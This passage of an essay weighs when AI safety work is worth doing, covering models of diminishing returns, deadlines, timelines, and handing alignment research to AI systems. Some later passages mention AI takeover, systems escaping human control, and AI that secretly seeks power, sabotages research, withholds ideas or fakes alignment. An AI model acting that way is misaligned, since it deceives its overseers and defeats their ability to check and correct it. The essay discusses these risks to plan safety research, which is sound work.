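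Taking the lowest estimate of every term gives a ratio of 0.12, and taking the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt admits that swapping one person's estimates for another's could change the answer from clearly favouring S to clearly favouring L. He lists the estimates for each term separately, so we can't tell what ratio any one researcher would have reached. But even the extremes support his more modest claim that neither problem is worth thousands of times as much as the other. If that claim is right, an unusually good opportunity on the less favoured problem can easily be better than an ordinary one on the other.

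He had a separate reason to expect too little work on S. If there is a 1 per cent chance that AI arrives soon, a person who spends twenty years preparing for that has a 99 per cent chance of looking as though she wasted them, and few people want to look foolish. People also like problems that are close and concrete, which would draw them to S, but he thought the fear of looking foolish was probably stronger.

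The probabilities are now out of date. If we drew the line twenty years from today, in 2046, Ord would have to consider S at least as likely as L, because his median date for transformative AI is 2038. With the other medians unchanged, that would raise v(S)/v(L) to at least 15. But those medians have probably changed too, since many more people now work on the safety of AI that might arrive soon, which lowers r(L)/r(S).

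### When work attracts more work

In the direct model, Cotton-Barratt assumes that extra work doesn't affect how much other people do. In his other model, he instead assumes that work on each problem grows exponentially because earlier work attracts more.

If a field has done 100 researcher-years of work and will have done 10,000 by its deadline, an extra year now raises the current total by 1 per cent. Since all later work grows out of earlier work, it also raises the final total by 1 per cent, to 10,100. With logarithmic returns, a 1 per cent increase adds the same chance of success whatever the total. If the deadline were later and the final total were a million, the extra year would lead to 10,000 more years of work instead of 100, but each would be worth a hundredth as much.

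The final total r therefore cancels, leaving only the work that people have already done, h. The less they have done, the larger the proportional increase from one more year:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S).

The relevance factor cancels too, because if the extra year raises the work in every later year by 1 per cent, it raises the weighted total by 1 per cent, however we weight those years. A year of research in 2026 may contribute almost nothing directly to the solution, but the people it attracts do much of their work near the deadline, when relevance is high. This agrees with Ord's view that early direct research is valuable mainly for its effect on later efforts.

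Five researchers at the institute estimated h(L)/h(S) at 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5 and 10. Using the medians, work on S comes out 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as work on L, so work on L is about one and a half times as valuable as work on S. The lowest and highest estimates of h(L)/h(S) change the 0.66 to 0.22 and 2.2.

This model favours the distant problem partly because its growth never levels off before the deadline, although a real field would eventually run out of recruits. The model also assumes that work on S attracts nobody to L, although someone who joins the field to prepare for AI within twenty years may well stay if AI doesn't arrive by then. Cotton-Barratt wasn't sure which problem this second assumption favours.

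He expected the truth to lie between the two models. We can describe the cases in between by adding a term, m, for the relevance-weighted work that an extra year causes other people to do later. An extra year of work on X is then worth

v(X) = p(X) × (n(X) + m(X))/r(X).

Suppose n(S) = 0.6 and n(L) = 0.4, which fits the median ratio of 1.5, and the other medians stay the same. If m is 0 for both problems, the answer is 3.3, as before. If an extra year on either problem attracts the equivalent of 2 years near the deadline, the answer falls to 2.4, because adding 2 to both n(S) and n(L) gives 2.6 and 2.4, which are nearly equal. If an extra year on the distant problem has time to attract the equivalent of 10 such years, while one on the near problem attracts 2, the answer is 0.55.

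Extra work can also drive other people away. Cotton-Barratt suggests that in the long term, other funders may spend less on a problem once extra work has used up some of the best opportunities, though the displaced money may still do some good elsewhere. If each extra year on either problem displaces the equivalent of 0.3 years of other people's work, n + m falls to 0.3 for S and 0.1 for L, and the answer rises to 6.6. A difference in relevance thus matters more when research attracts nobody or puts others off than when it brings many people into a field.

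### Deadlines in 10 and 50 years

In the direct model, the shortfall affects r as well as n, because r counts early work at its reduced relevance. The two effects partly offset each other. To see by how much, suppose a near problem has a deadline in 10 years and a distant one has a deadline in 50. The same constant number of people work on each, and their work loses half its relevance for each decade it precedes the deadline.

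Work now has a relevance of 1/2 on the near problem and 1/32 on the distant one, so n(S)/n(L) is 16. To find r, we add up the relevance of all the work between now and the deadline, T years away. For a constant staff of one researcher, this gives

r = (10/ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/10)).

The near problem receives 7.2 relevance-weighted years of work, and the distant one receives 14.0. People work on the distant problem for five times as long, but its weighted total is only 1.9 times as large because the early decades get so little weight. More than half of that total comes from the last ten years.

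If the problems are equally likely to arise, work now is worth 16 × 1.9 = 31 times as much on the near one. With no shortfall, n would be 1 for both and the totals would be 10 and 50 years, so work on the near problem would be worth only 5 times as much. The shortfall therefore multiplies the near problem's advantage by about 6. Multiplying the n ratio of 16 by the unweighted totals' ratio of 5 gives 80, which is too high because it applies the shortfall to one's own work but not to everyone else's.

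The table also includes the case in which the number of researchers on each problem doubles every decade, whatever she does. It gives r in years of work by one researcher at today's staffing.

| Staffing and relevance | r(S) | r(L) | n(S)/n(L) | v(S)/v(L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant staff, no shortfall | 10 | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| Constant staff, relevance halves each decade | 7.2 | 14.0 | 16 | 31 |
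| Staff doubles each decade, no shortfall | 14.4 | 447 | 1 | 31 |
| Staff doubles each decade, relevance halves each decade | 10.8 | 231 | 16 | 341 |

If staff numbers stay constant, the distant problem would have to be 31 times as likely to arise as the near one for work on each now to be equally valuable. This figure depends heavily on how fast relevance falls, which nobody has measured. If relevance halves every 20 years instead of every 10, the figure drops to 11.

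The last row also depends on why the staff grows. The growth model attributes the same doubling to earlier work. If both problems are equally likely and have received the same amount of work so far, an extra year is equally valuable on either under that model, so the answer is 1 instead of 341. Before applying the formula to a growing field, we therefore need to know whether today's research attracts the newcomers or they would come anyway.

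### Do returns really diminish this way?

Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that his models' results depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. Some evidence for this assumption comes from whole fields of research. He cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources for science grow exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, since each doubling of resources takes about the same time and yields about the same number of discoveries. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has also grown roughly linearly while spending has risen exponentially, though there may be other reasons for that.

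Returns to work can be logarithmic across a field's many problems, but they needn't be for any one problem. Cotton-Barratt explains the pattern by supposing that a field has about the same number of problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty, and that difficult problems are no more valuable than easy ones. If researchers solve the easiest first, each tenfold increase in work yields about the same benefit. He also tried a spreadsheet model in which people work on all the remaining problems at once. If returns were logarithmic, the value of an extra unit of work would halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units. With 100 problems, that value fell by a factor of only about 1.4, because the field was running out of problems and people could concentrate on those that remained. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9, close to the predicted 2.

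Returns may diminish more slowly in new fields. Cotton-Barratt also reports a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but with its square root in young ones. It isn't clear how well such a count measures progress. If progress does follow the square root, an extra unit of work is worth 1/√x instead of 1/x, so a tenfold difference in total work changes its value by a factor of only 3.2. The 2015 medians then give 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2 = 1.04, and the near problem's advantage disappears. This is a serious objection to the figure of 3.3, because AI safety was a young field in 2015.

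Square-root returns also make it harder to compare two problems without knowing how difficult they are. With logarithmic returns, an extra unit of work is worth the same on two problems even if one is a hundred times harder, as long as their ranges of difficulty are equally wide and people will do the same total work on each. That total must also fall within both ranges. With square-root returns and the same total work on each, the extra unit is worth a tenth as much on the harder problem. The figure of 1.04 assumes that S and L are equally hard.

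In the example with deadlines in 10 and 50 years, square-root returns reduce the near problem's advantage from a factor of 31 to 22. Without a shortfall, they reduce it from 5 to 2.2. The shortfall therefore multiplies the advantage by 10 under square-root returns, instead of 6, because the change in r offsets less of the change in n.

The EA Forum post *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, about how much people or machines gain by thinking for longer, raises a more basic objection. Logarithmic returns are commonly explained by saying that people take the easy opportunities first and that opportunities range over many orders of magnitude. The post objects that "to a large extent this model assumes the conclusion." The same is true of the derivation for a single problem. The chance of success with x years of work is the probability that D is no greater than x, so spreading D evenly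 over orders of magnitude is the same as assuming logarithmic returns. That assumption describes what someone who doesn't know D should expect, but it gives no evidence about how hard problems actually behave.

The same post offers some support that doesn't depend on this assumption. The expected quality of the best proposal grows at most logarithmically with the number of proposals, unless they include rare ones that are enormously better than the rest. If quality follows a normal distribution, growth is even slower. The best of 100 proposals is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above it. But this result is about the quality of a plan, which may not translate directly into the chance of solving a problem by its deadline.

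### How much uncertainty the assumption needs

The derivation also leaves out luck, since its premise is that exactly D years of work will solve the problem. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models the search in more detail. A solver spends resources to think up approaches, each with the same chance of being valid, and divides her effort among them. Only effort on a valid approach can succeed, and it does so at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy. Difficulty in this model means how slowly work on a valid approach succeeds, whereas in Cotton-Barratt's it means the total work required.

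If the solver knows the difficulty, her best plan is to put the same effort into each approach and never return to it. Each approach then has the same chance of success, and returns are not logarithmic. Suppose each approach takes a researcher-year and has a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding. After 10 years, the chance that every earlier approach has failed and the next one succeeds is 0.9^10 × 0.1, or 3.5 per cent. After 100 years, it is about 0.0003 per cent. The value of an extra year has fallen by a factor of 13,000. Under the 1/x rule, it would have fallen by a factor of 10.

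Wu's main case has two possible difficulties, easy and hard. Wu doesn't test the 1/x rule, but we can extend the example to see how much uncertainty the rule requires. For simplicity, the table assumes that the chance of success at a given difficulty is the same every year, and that the difficulties in each row are equally likely.

| Possible chances of success per year | Fall in the value of an extra year, from 10 to 100 years of work | Fall from 100 to 1,000 years |
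|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 13,000-fold | To practically nothing |
| 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000 | 40-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 1 in 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 | 9.6-fold | 10.2-fold |
| The 1/x rule | 10-fold | 10-fold |

Four possible difficulties, spaced evenly over three orders of magnitude, come very close to the rule, but two are not enough. Luck therefore barely weakens Cotton-Barratt's assumption as long as people are this uncertain about a problem's difficulty. The assumption is weaker for problems they understand fairly well, and near problems are more likely to be well understood. For such problems, the value of an extra year depends on whether the total work is likely to end up close to the amount required.

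Wu also finds that when the solver doesn't know how hard the problem is, she should sometimes return to approaches she has abandoned. If a second approach also fails, she has more reason to think that the problem is hard, so the first approach's failure is weaker evidence that it was flawed. New approaches also look less promising, and they take effort to think up. In one of Wu's examples, the solver works on the first approach for 1.06 units of time and on the second for another 1.06, then divides 0.13 units between the two before starting a third. Giving early work on an abandoned approach a relevance factor of zero could therefore be a mistake, because people may later need to return to that approach.

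The 1/x rule can also fail when people know roughly the minimum that a solution requires. Raising the budget for a new vaccine from $1 million to $2 million adds almost nothing to the chance of protecting billions of people, because distributing it costs far more than that. Suppose that two problems each need at least 1,000 researcher-years, and that other people will do 300 on the near problem and 3,000 on the distant one. Under the rule, an extra year is worth ten times as much on the near problem, but it is actually worth nothing there. If the researcher is only 90 per cent sure that the minimum is real, an extra year on the near problem keeps about a tenth of the value the rule gives it, which cancels the tenfold advantage. Serial depth can make the rule fail in the same way.

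## When the shortfall should change priorities

A low relevance factor isn't enough to change what somebody should work on. Early research may fall far short of later research, and the same project may still be her best choice. The shortfall has its full effect on a decision when:

- the relevance factor, n, differs between the options
- the work is valuable for its results, not for the people it trains or attracts
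- results for one problem don't help to solve the other
- better-informed people will in fact do the later work
- people know roughly when the deadline is

Suppose a researcher can either test an AI system that a company will release next year or design safeguards for the systems of 2060. If n is 0.9 for the test and 0.05 for the safeguards, the safeguards must be 18 times better in other respects to match the test. But if she is choosing between two kinds of safeguard for 2060, both with an n of 0.05, the shortfall doesn't affect her choice. One of the five researchers who estimated n(S)/n(L) for Cotton-Barratt gave exactly 1, which implies that the shortfall is no reason to prefer the near AI problem, even if early work falls very far short on both. Equal factors cancel only when both options are direct research, though. If she could spend the year recruiting instead, an n of 0.05 counts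 fully against the safeguards.

An engineer who checks a confidential design and reports to a single client contributes only her findings, so n applies to her whole contribution. A doctoral student who studies the same design also trains herself for a career, and her thesis may bring other people into the field. Such side effects can be worth as much when she works on a distant problem as when she works on a near one, so a difference in n matters less for work like hers, and in Cotton-Barratt's growth model it doesn't matter at all.

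The better choice between two problems can change if work on one also helps with the other. A study of how one company approves its releases in 2027 will probably be useless in 2060, but a method for inspecting any neural network might still be useful. Suppose work aimed at the near problem is worth 1 and work aimed at the distant one is worth 1.5. If near work also contributes half as much to the distant problem as work aimed at it would, and distant work contributes nothing to the near problem, near work is worth 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 and becomes the better choice. People who favour preparing for early AI often claim that near work does help with the distant problem more than the reverse. They say that rules for AI companies would be useful whenever dangerous AI arrived, while teaching school pupils about AI safety helps only if it arrives late. The claim is plausible for rules but less so for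 technical work that depends on current designs.

Leaving work to better-informed people also makes sense only if they are likely enough to do it. If n is 0.2, a year of research now is worth a fifth of a year near the deadline, so she should pass her resources on only if there is more than a 20 per cent chance that somebody will use them well. A public agency with permanent staff for the problem might easily meet that standard, but a small field that depends on one donor might not, since the donor could lose interest. Her waiting also has to make the later work possible, for example by leaving money to pay for it. If other people would do the same amount anyway, her waiting adds nothing. Their work may make hers redundant, but that is a reason for her to do something else rather than save the task for later.

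### Deadlines that only present people can meet

Ord's advice to leave most direct research until later works best if the deadline is distant and people know it. Cotton-Barratt replies that the deadline might come early. If AI becomes dangerous in 2070, people who understand it much better than we do will have had decades to prepare, but if it becomes dangerous in 2030, only people working now can do anything about it. Their work would also make up a larger share of all the work on the problem, so each year of it would add more. He thinks this might outweigh the large benefits of capacity-building, which can take decades to produce results.

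An early deadline also affects what kind of direct research is worth doing. Researchers with decades to spare can look for a comprehensive solution, but Cotton-Barratt suggests that those with little time may do better to assume that AI will take a particular form and solve the problem for that case. They would knowingly accept a high risk that their work proves irrelevant for a chance of having a solution ready in time. He therefore leaned towards separate efforts for early and late AI instead of one strategy for both.

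### A threshold of 3 per cent

Suppose a single problem has a deadline in either 10 or 50 years. To find how likely the earlier deadline must be to justify working now, we can compare an extra year of work now with an extra year a decade from now, just after that deadline would have passed. As in the earlier comparison, we assume constant staffing, logarithmic returns and relevance that halves for each decade between the work and the deadline.

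Work now has an n of 1/2 if the deadline is early and 1/32 if it is late. Work in ten years is worth nothing if the deadline was early, and has an n of 1/16 if it is late. Waiting therefore doubles the value of the work in one case and destroys it in the other. As in the comparison formula, we divide each n by the total relevance-weighted work, which is 7.2 years for the early deadline and 14.0 for the late one. If q is the probability of the early deadline, work now is worth

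q × (1/2)/7.2 + (1 − q) × (1/32)/14.0,

and work in ten years is worth

(1 − q) × (1/16)/14.0.

Work now is worth more when q/(1 − q) is greater than 1/31, or when q is above 1/32 (about 3 per cent). At 10 per cent, it is worth more than twice as much.

This calculation assumes that the same work would help with either deadline. If work for the early deadline is useless for the late one, the threshold rises to 2/33, or about 6 per cent, because a researcher who prepares for the early deadline gives up the late case entirely. The calculation also assumes diminishing returns, which matter about as much. If every unit of relevant work added the same chance of success, the threshold would be 1/17 for transferable work and 1/9 for work that doesn't transfer. If the number of researchers doubled every decade regardless of what she did, the late problem would receive so much work that the threshold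 would fall to 0.3 per cent.

A steeper shortfall also lowers the threshold, even though it seems like a reason to wait. If work lost three-quarters of its relevance each decade instead of half, a 0.9 per cent chance of the early deadline would be enough. The threshold falls because a researcher who waits ten years is still forty years from the late deadline, and work done that early would be worth very little by then.

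If someone can wait longer, the early deadline has to be much more likely for work now to beat the same work done later. The table shows this minimum probability for various delays.

| Delay | Threshold if the work transfers | Threshold if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3% | 6% |
| 20 years | 9% | 11% |
| 30 years | 18% | 21% |
| 40 years | 33% | 34% |
| Until just before year 50 | 50% | 51% |

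The 3 per cent figure therefore suits a researcher deciding whether to delay a project for a decade, but not a donor who could leave money in a fund for nearly fifty years. Even ignoring interest, the donor should spend the money now only if the early deadline is at least as likely as the late one.

The argument also depends on how well people know the early date. If it were exactly ten years away, the best plan would be to wait nine years. Work done then would have an n of 0.93 for the early deadline and 0.058 for the late one, both nearly twice their present values. The 3 per cent threshold is a reason to meet the early deadline, but a reason to start immediately only if nobody knows when in the coming decade that deadline might fall.

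In the extreme case, people know nothing about the timing except that the deadline has, say, a 5 per cent chance of arriving in any year. If a year goes by without it, the deadline is on average as far away as it was before. A researcher who waits is then no closer to it, so her work is no more relevant, and she has run a 5 per cent risk of being too late. Ten years of waiting cost her 40 per cent of her expected contribution, however steep the shortfall is. (This treats relevance as depending only on how far off the deadline is. If tools made her 7 per cent more productive every year regardless, and other people's work had no effect on the value of hers, waiting would gain slightly more than it cost.)

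AI forecasts may favour waiting even less. Ord's range of dates is so wide that if his median date passed without transformative AI, he would probably have to expect a longer wait than he does today. A researcher who put off her work until then to be nearer the deadline could end up further from it. Ord also gives a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, which is above every threshold in the table for delays of 10 or 20 years.

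The halving is only an illustration, but *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a reason to expect relevance to rise. As superintelligent AI gets closer, researchers will be more confident that the techniques they study are the ones its developers will use. The paper makes an exception for research that doesn't depend on a system's architecture. If such research stayed equally relevant, waiting would gain nothing, and any chance of an early deadline would favour doing it now.

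### Dividing a field between early and late deadlines

A field as a whole can prepare for both deadlines. One writer on AI timelines imagined 500 people working on a problem whose deadline is equally likely to be 10 or 20 years away. To spend equal hours on the two cases, they have to spend the whole first decade on the early one, because they will have the second decade for the late one.

Equal hours are also the best division here if returns are logarithmic, nothing transfers, and early work doesn't fall short. If the early deadline has a smaller probability p, the best share of the first decade to spend on the early case is 2p. At 25 per cent, the early case should get half the decade, even though the late deadline is three times as likely.

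A shortfall increases the share of the first decade that should go to the early deadline. If relevance halves with each decade before the deadline, work in the first decade is half as relevant to the late deadline as to the early one. The best share is then 3p, where p is the chance of the early deadline, so a 25 per cent chance justifies spending three-quarters of the first decade on it, and anything above 33 per cent justifies spending all of it. Here, as Ord expected, the shortfall moves direct research on the distant case into the future, but it doesn't reduce the amount of direct research people should do today.

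The model assumes that people can do all work on the late case equally well in the second decade, except that the work becomes more relevant over time. This assumption fails for a programme with a long series of steps that must be done in order, because the last steps would miss the late deadline if the first ones started too late.

### Leverage on short and long timelines

In January 2026, Forethought questioned the common view that people can do the most good by preparing for AI to arrive very soon. It compared scenarios in which AI systems fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each, it considered a strategy's leverage, defined as its expected impact if that scenario occurs. Leverage leaves out how likely the scenario is, so anyone using it to choose a strategy still has to multiply by the probability.

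Leverage depends on more than n and the amount of other work. To value efforts to prevent AI from taking control from humanity, Forethought multiplies the reduction in risk by the value of the future people would have without a takeover, so a given reduction is worth less if civilisation is likely to go badly for some other reason. To value efforts to improve that future, such as preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, Forethought multiplies the improvement by the chance that there is no AI takeover.

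People would understand more in the later scenarios, which is a reason to favour them. If automation comes in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, people have eight or eighteen more years to make progress in science, mathematics, philosophy and the design of institutions, perhaps with help from AI systems like today's. They will also understand the dangers better. Forethought points out that some of these, including coups carried out with AI and a gradual loss of human influence, have been publicly analysed in depth only in the last few years. In another decade or two, people might find much better ways to help.

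But other people benefit from better understanding too. On longer timelines, governments and donors will have had more time to notice the risk of a takeover, and will know more about how to spend their money. Forethought therefore expects fewer great opportunities to reduce the risk in those scenarios. The world would be more likely to deal with it adequately without extra help.

Forethought gives researchers and funders different advice about preventing a takeover. It says that researchers and policymakers who already know the subject well and can start at once should plausibly focus on short timelines, while funders should concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035. If AI arrives very soon, there will be too few skilled people and too little time to train more, so tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend usefully. With more time, funders can start organisations and pay for training,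 and they might be able to hire AI systems as researchers.

The relevance factor helps explain this difference. If people will understand a problem much better in 2035, a researcher's results from today are worth relatively little for that scenario. The same improvement makes a funder's saved money worth more, because somebody better informed will spend it. Growth also strengthens the funder's case. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with its time and money, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At those rates, it would grow to between two and six times its size from the end of 2027 to the end of 2035.

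It also estimates, in two separate sets of guesses, that the future without a takeover is worth about 30 and 50 per cent more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes extreme concentration of power more likely. If a researcher could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, she would have to lower it by more than 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario, depending on the estimate, to have greater leverage there. If she could lower it by 2 points, she would have greater leverage in the 2027 scenario on either estimate, but she should still prepare for 2035 if she thinks it is three times as likely.

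Forethought admits that these guesses are fragile, and says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made the short scenario come out best. The two people who made the guesses ranked the three scenarios in the same order but gave very different absolute values. One valued the future in the 2027 scenario at 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other at 0.044. As of October 2026, the end of 2027 is also less than fifteen months away, so a researcher has much less time to prepare for that scenario than when Forethought wrote.

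Forethought tentatively recommends that people trying to improve a future without a takeover focus on timelines around 2045. Its main reason is that people are more likely to avoid a takeover in those timelines, so any improvement they make is more likely to count. It isn't sure that they could also improve the future more in those timelines.

### Can long-range work wait?

One reader of a list of such arguments made a simple case for prioritizing short timelines. People must do the work now if AI arrives soon, but lose little by doing it later if AI arrives late. So they should start with work for the early scenario and move on to the rest if there is time.

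Forethought rejects the first step. It warns that postponing all work aimed at longer timelines has drawbacks, and that starting now is often useful for some strategies. Building a strong AI safety community in China would probably take a long time, and would matter most if AI arrived late enough for Chinese companies to take the lead. A politician who wins a junior office today might hold a powerful one in 2040. People who start such projects only after AI has failed to arrive early may have too few years left to finish them.

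The simple argument works much better for direct research. A researcher who spends five years on the safety of current systems, and then learns that transformative AI is still decades away, can change her subject. Forethought agrees that direct work for short timelines builds a research community that could turn to other problems later. Switching is therefore only moderately hard for people with general research skills. It would be harder for an organisation that had let its recruitment and training lapse to save time.

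### Does neglect favour short timelines?

Another reader, replying to Ord's 2026 essay, thought most people should focus on short timelines. He argued that fewer people will have worked on the problem by an early deadline, that work is easier to aim at the right target because less will have changed, and that the risk is higher. He also put the chance of AI fully automating its own research and development at about 25 per cent within two and a half years and 50 per cent within five. Someone with that forecast doesn't need much extra leverage to favour the early scenario.

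An example about a master's degree shows how strongly such considerations can affect a decision. A student would study public policy in 2027 and 2028, and the degree would make her 40 per cent more effective until 2036. Suppose that 15 per cent of the important decisions about AI come before 2029, 45 per cent from 2029 to 2036, and the rest afterwards. If she goes straight to work, she can influence 60 per cent of the decisions. If she takes the degree, she misses the early ones but has the equivalent of 1.4 × 45 = 63 per cent influence, so the degree is slightly better.

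The example then triples the weight of the years before 2029, because work in them is more neglected and easier to aim. Going straight to work is now worth 90, and the degree is still worth 63. The writer who made up the example conceded that the factor of three might be completely wrong, since it came from answers to a somewhat different survey question, but any factor above 1.2 is enough to reverse the decision.

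Higher risk is a weaker reason than neglect. People may be able to prevent more harm when the risk is high, but only if they can still affect it. If a company developed superintelligent AI next year while racing its competitors, hardly anyone outside that company and a few governments could do much. A young researcher with no influence might contribute more in a scenario that gave her ten years to become useful, even if the risk were lower.

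It is also unclear how neglected short timelines are. A forum reader of *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* thought that the AI safety community gave medium and long timelines far too little priority, perhaps because of social biases. Ord similarly thinks that specialists may be doing so much to prepare for early AI that they are betting on it instead of hedging against it, although he thinks governments and the wider world prepare too little. He isn't certain, because it is hard to find out what everyone is working on.

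Even if the impression is right, it doesn't settle which scenario is more neglected, because the relevant measure is all the work people do by the deadline, not just today's. A distant problem that only fifty people work on today may receive far more work by 2060 than a near problem that a thousand people work on now will receive by 2029. Today's numbers matter more if current work attracts later work, as in Cotton-Barratt's growth model.

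Acting as though AI will arrive soon can also do harm if it doesn't. One reader objected that AI companies use the possibility of an early arrival to justify racing ahead, arguing that they need to be in front to make it safe. If so, preparing for an early deadline may bring it closer. Cotton-Barratt worried that if a large effort gives the impression that AI is certain to arrive soon, the people behind it may look silly if it doesn't, and find it harder to get attention for the later danger. He thought they could guard against this, presumably by being open about how uncertain they are.

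A researcher has one career and may have to choose between work suited to early AI and work suited to late AI, but a government can fund both. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord recommended that governments hedge against early AI while also building institutions, treaties and technical approaches that may need many years. He added that uncertainty about when AI will arrive doesn't justify planning for whichever date is most convenient.

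## Alignment research that AI systems may later do better

A researcher who puts off alignment work today may be leaving it to AI systems, perhaps within a few years, whereas one who put it off in 2014 could expect better-informed people with better tools to do it later. This makes alignment an especially hard test of the argument for waiting, because the tools could improve enormously but arrive too late to use.

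Project Uranus could wait because the new tool came sixty years before the result was first used. In alignment, the same advances may produce both the tool and the danger. Suppose AI systems can do alignment research ten times as fast as today's field. If they arrive a year before the deadline, they can do ten years' worth of today's work, but if they arrive a month before it, they can do only ten months' worth.

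The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that AI systems capable of escaping human control would also be capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts. He therefore thinks somebody would probably have systems that can do this research for a while before losing control of them. But that period might be short, and people might fail to get good research out of the systems in that time.

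### Putting off the coding

In January 2025, an AI safety researcher made a New Year's resolution not to start a large project without a clear reason for doing it that year. AI agents could already complete coding tasks that took machine-learning researchers up to two hours, and he expected them to improve quickly, though he thought they were improving more slowly at coming up with ideas. He suggested a working assumption that the coding time for a project halves every year. A project would then take a quarter of the engineering time in two years, so a researcher should explain before starting why it has to happen now.

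He borrowed the wait calculation from space travel, but his argument doesn't require the delayed project to finish sooner. Suppose a project needs eight months of coding and four months of thinking. If the researcher starts now, she finishes in month 12. If she starts in two years, better tools cut the coding to two months, and she finishes in month 30. Waiting saves her six months of work, so the early project has a relevance factor, n, of 0.5 from better tools alone.

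Her time on this project will therefore be worth twice as much in two years. If she has equally useful work to do in the meantime, waiting is better unless the result is more likely than not to arrive too late. If the chance of being too late is 25 per cent, waiting still gives her 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 times the value of starting now. Diminishing returns weaken this conclusion, since an extra result is worth more if the deadline comes early and few people have worked on the problem.

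The same researcher asked whether each paper he had contributed to in 2024 was better done then or later. He judged that half were mistimed, even though all of them had got into conferences at the first attempt or seemed likely to, and some were heavily cited. One paper described a contest between attacks on language models and defences against them. The outcome depended on how capable the models were, and the models in the study were already out of date. He thought somebody could do the same study in 2026 with much less effort and get more relevant results.

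This was one person's judgement of his own papers, made at most a year after he worked on them. He considered loss of relevance and the effort of coding but deliberately left out redundancy, although another group had independently done much of the work in one paper and published it a week later. He also left out what he had learned. He was sure the year's work had made him a stronger researcher, and doubted he could have gained the experience without doing some of it. A mistimed paper may therefore still have been a good use of a junior researcher's year.

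He would still start some kinds of work at once, including work meant to influence policy or introduce a new research agenda. Ideas take time to spread, so delaying this work does more harm than delaying coding. But he warned that if AI is coming soon, such work is worthwhile only if it can change what other people do before AI arrives. Someone with no reputation and no plan for reaching the right audience might achieve nothing. One reader thought this applied to all safety research, since a result is unlikely to matter unless it leads someone with power to make a better decision.

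Another reader took the argument as advice to prepare for a final sprint on safety, just before AI becomes too strong to control, but worried that people might misjudge the moment. Starting too late could be much worse than starting too early. If coding time halves every year, a team that starts a year too early spends twice as long coding as it had to, while a team that starts a year too late may have no use for the result.

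A sprint also needs preparation. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* suggests postponing projects that need a lot of research and development, but building the systems for automated safety research early. It quotes an optimistic guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that people might have one year with AI that triples the pace of research and another with AI that multiplies it by ten, but lose half the benefit to delays in deploying the AI and other difficulties. He thinks they would gain about six extra years of progress in total. Without losses, the gain would be 11 years (2 from the first year and 9 from the second), so preparation that cut the loss from a half to a quarter would add nearly three years of progress.

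### Handing unfinished work to AI systems

Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that theoretical work that would take people decades can be worth starting even when the deadline is near, because AI systems could finish it. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda gives people something specific to ask of a capable AI. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. The argument applies mainly to fields that may have no practical use for a long time, such as agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal agent would reason and decide.

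If Nesov is right, serial depth is less of an obstacle. People who can complete only two of eight steps before AI takes over the research haven't necessarily wasted their effort, because AI systems may complete the other six quickly. The early steps also teach people which directions are promising.

However, somebody has to assign the agenda to the AI systems. Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that if the leaders of an AI company don't respect a line of research, their AI workforce probably won't pursue it, and the early work will have been wasted. He concluded that researchers should try to build credibility and wide agreement on why their agenda matters. John Wentworth disagreed, because no company had kept a lasting lead and outsiders could already use nearly the best models for their own research. He thought researchers should learn to use AI researchers well instead of trying to persuade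 companies. Others answered that companies might keep most of their computing power for themselves, or stop selling access to models too dangerous to release.

Another reader, Charbel-Raphaël, thought that short timelines make such research less useful, probably by a factor of ten. He accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing. But he argued that if AI is only months or a few years away, writing the paper takes time from work on the safety of existing systems. A flawed agenda could also do harm by committing AI researchers to bad ideas. His factor of ten is a guess, like Ord's one-tenth, but Ord thought the deadline was too far away for direct research, while Charbel-Raphaël feared it was too close for theory.

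### Research that people can check

People can leave research to AI systems only if they can tell whether the results are good. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work by how people check it. The easiest work to check has a score that should go up. Normal science is harder to check, but experiments show whether an idea works. In conceptual research, people can do little to check a result except think about the argument.

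Much alignment research is normal science, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it, because people have a good record of evaluating science. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, where experts already disagree about which human work is good. Researchers evaluating a colleague's paper usually also have evidence that she was trying to get it right. They may lack that evidence about an AI system, which might have learned to produce work that merely looks convincing. A system secretly seeking power could also sabotage the research or withhold its best ideas.

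He therefore suggests automating the experimental work first. AI systems could then run a huge number of experiments on detecting sabotage and checking difficult arguments, which could make it safer to automate the conceptual work. This order gives people a reason to do conceptual work now and leave experiments with clear measures until later. It also fits the view that the most philosophical safety research would survive a change of paradigm. But conceptual work is also hard to check when people do it, so they may spend years on a wrong approach without finding out.

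Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, makes a similar division and gives dates for it. Africa works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In March 2026, he expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment, such as running a set experiment or implementing a published method, within 6 to 12 months. He did not expect that within 18 months AI would also take over turning vague worries into precise questions or deciding which questions matter. An example of the first task is defining deceptive alignment (a system's pretence of sharing its developers' goals) precisely enough to write a test for it.

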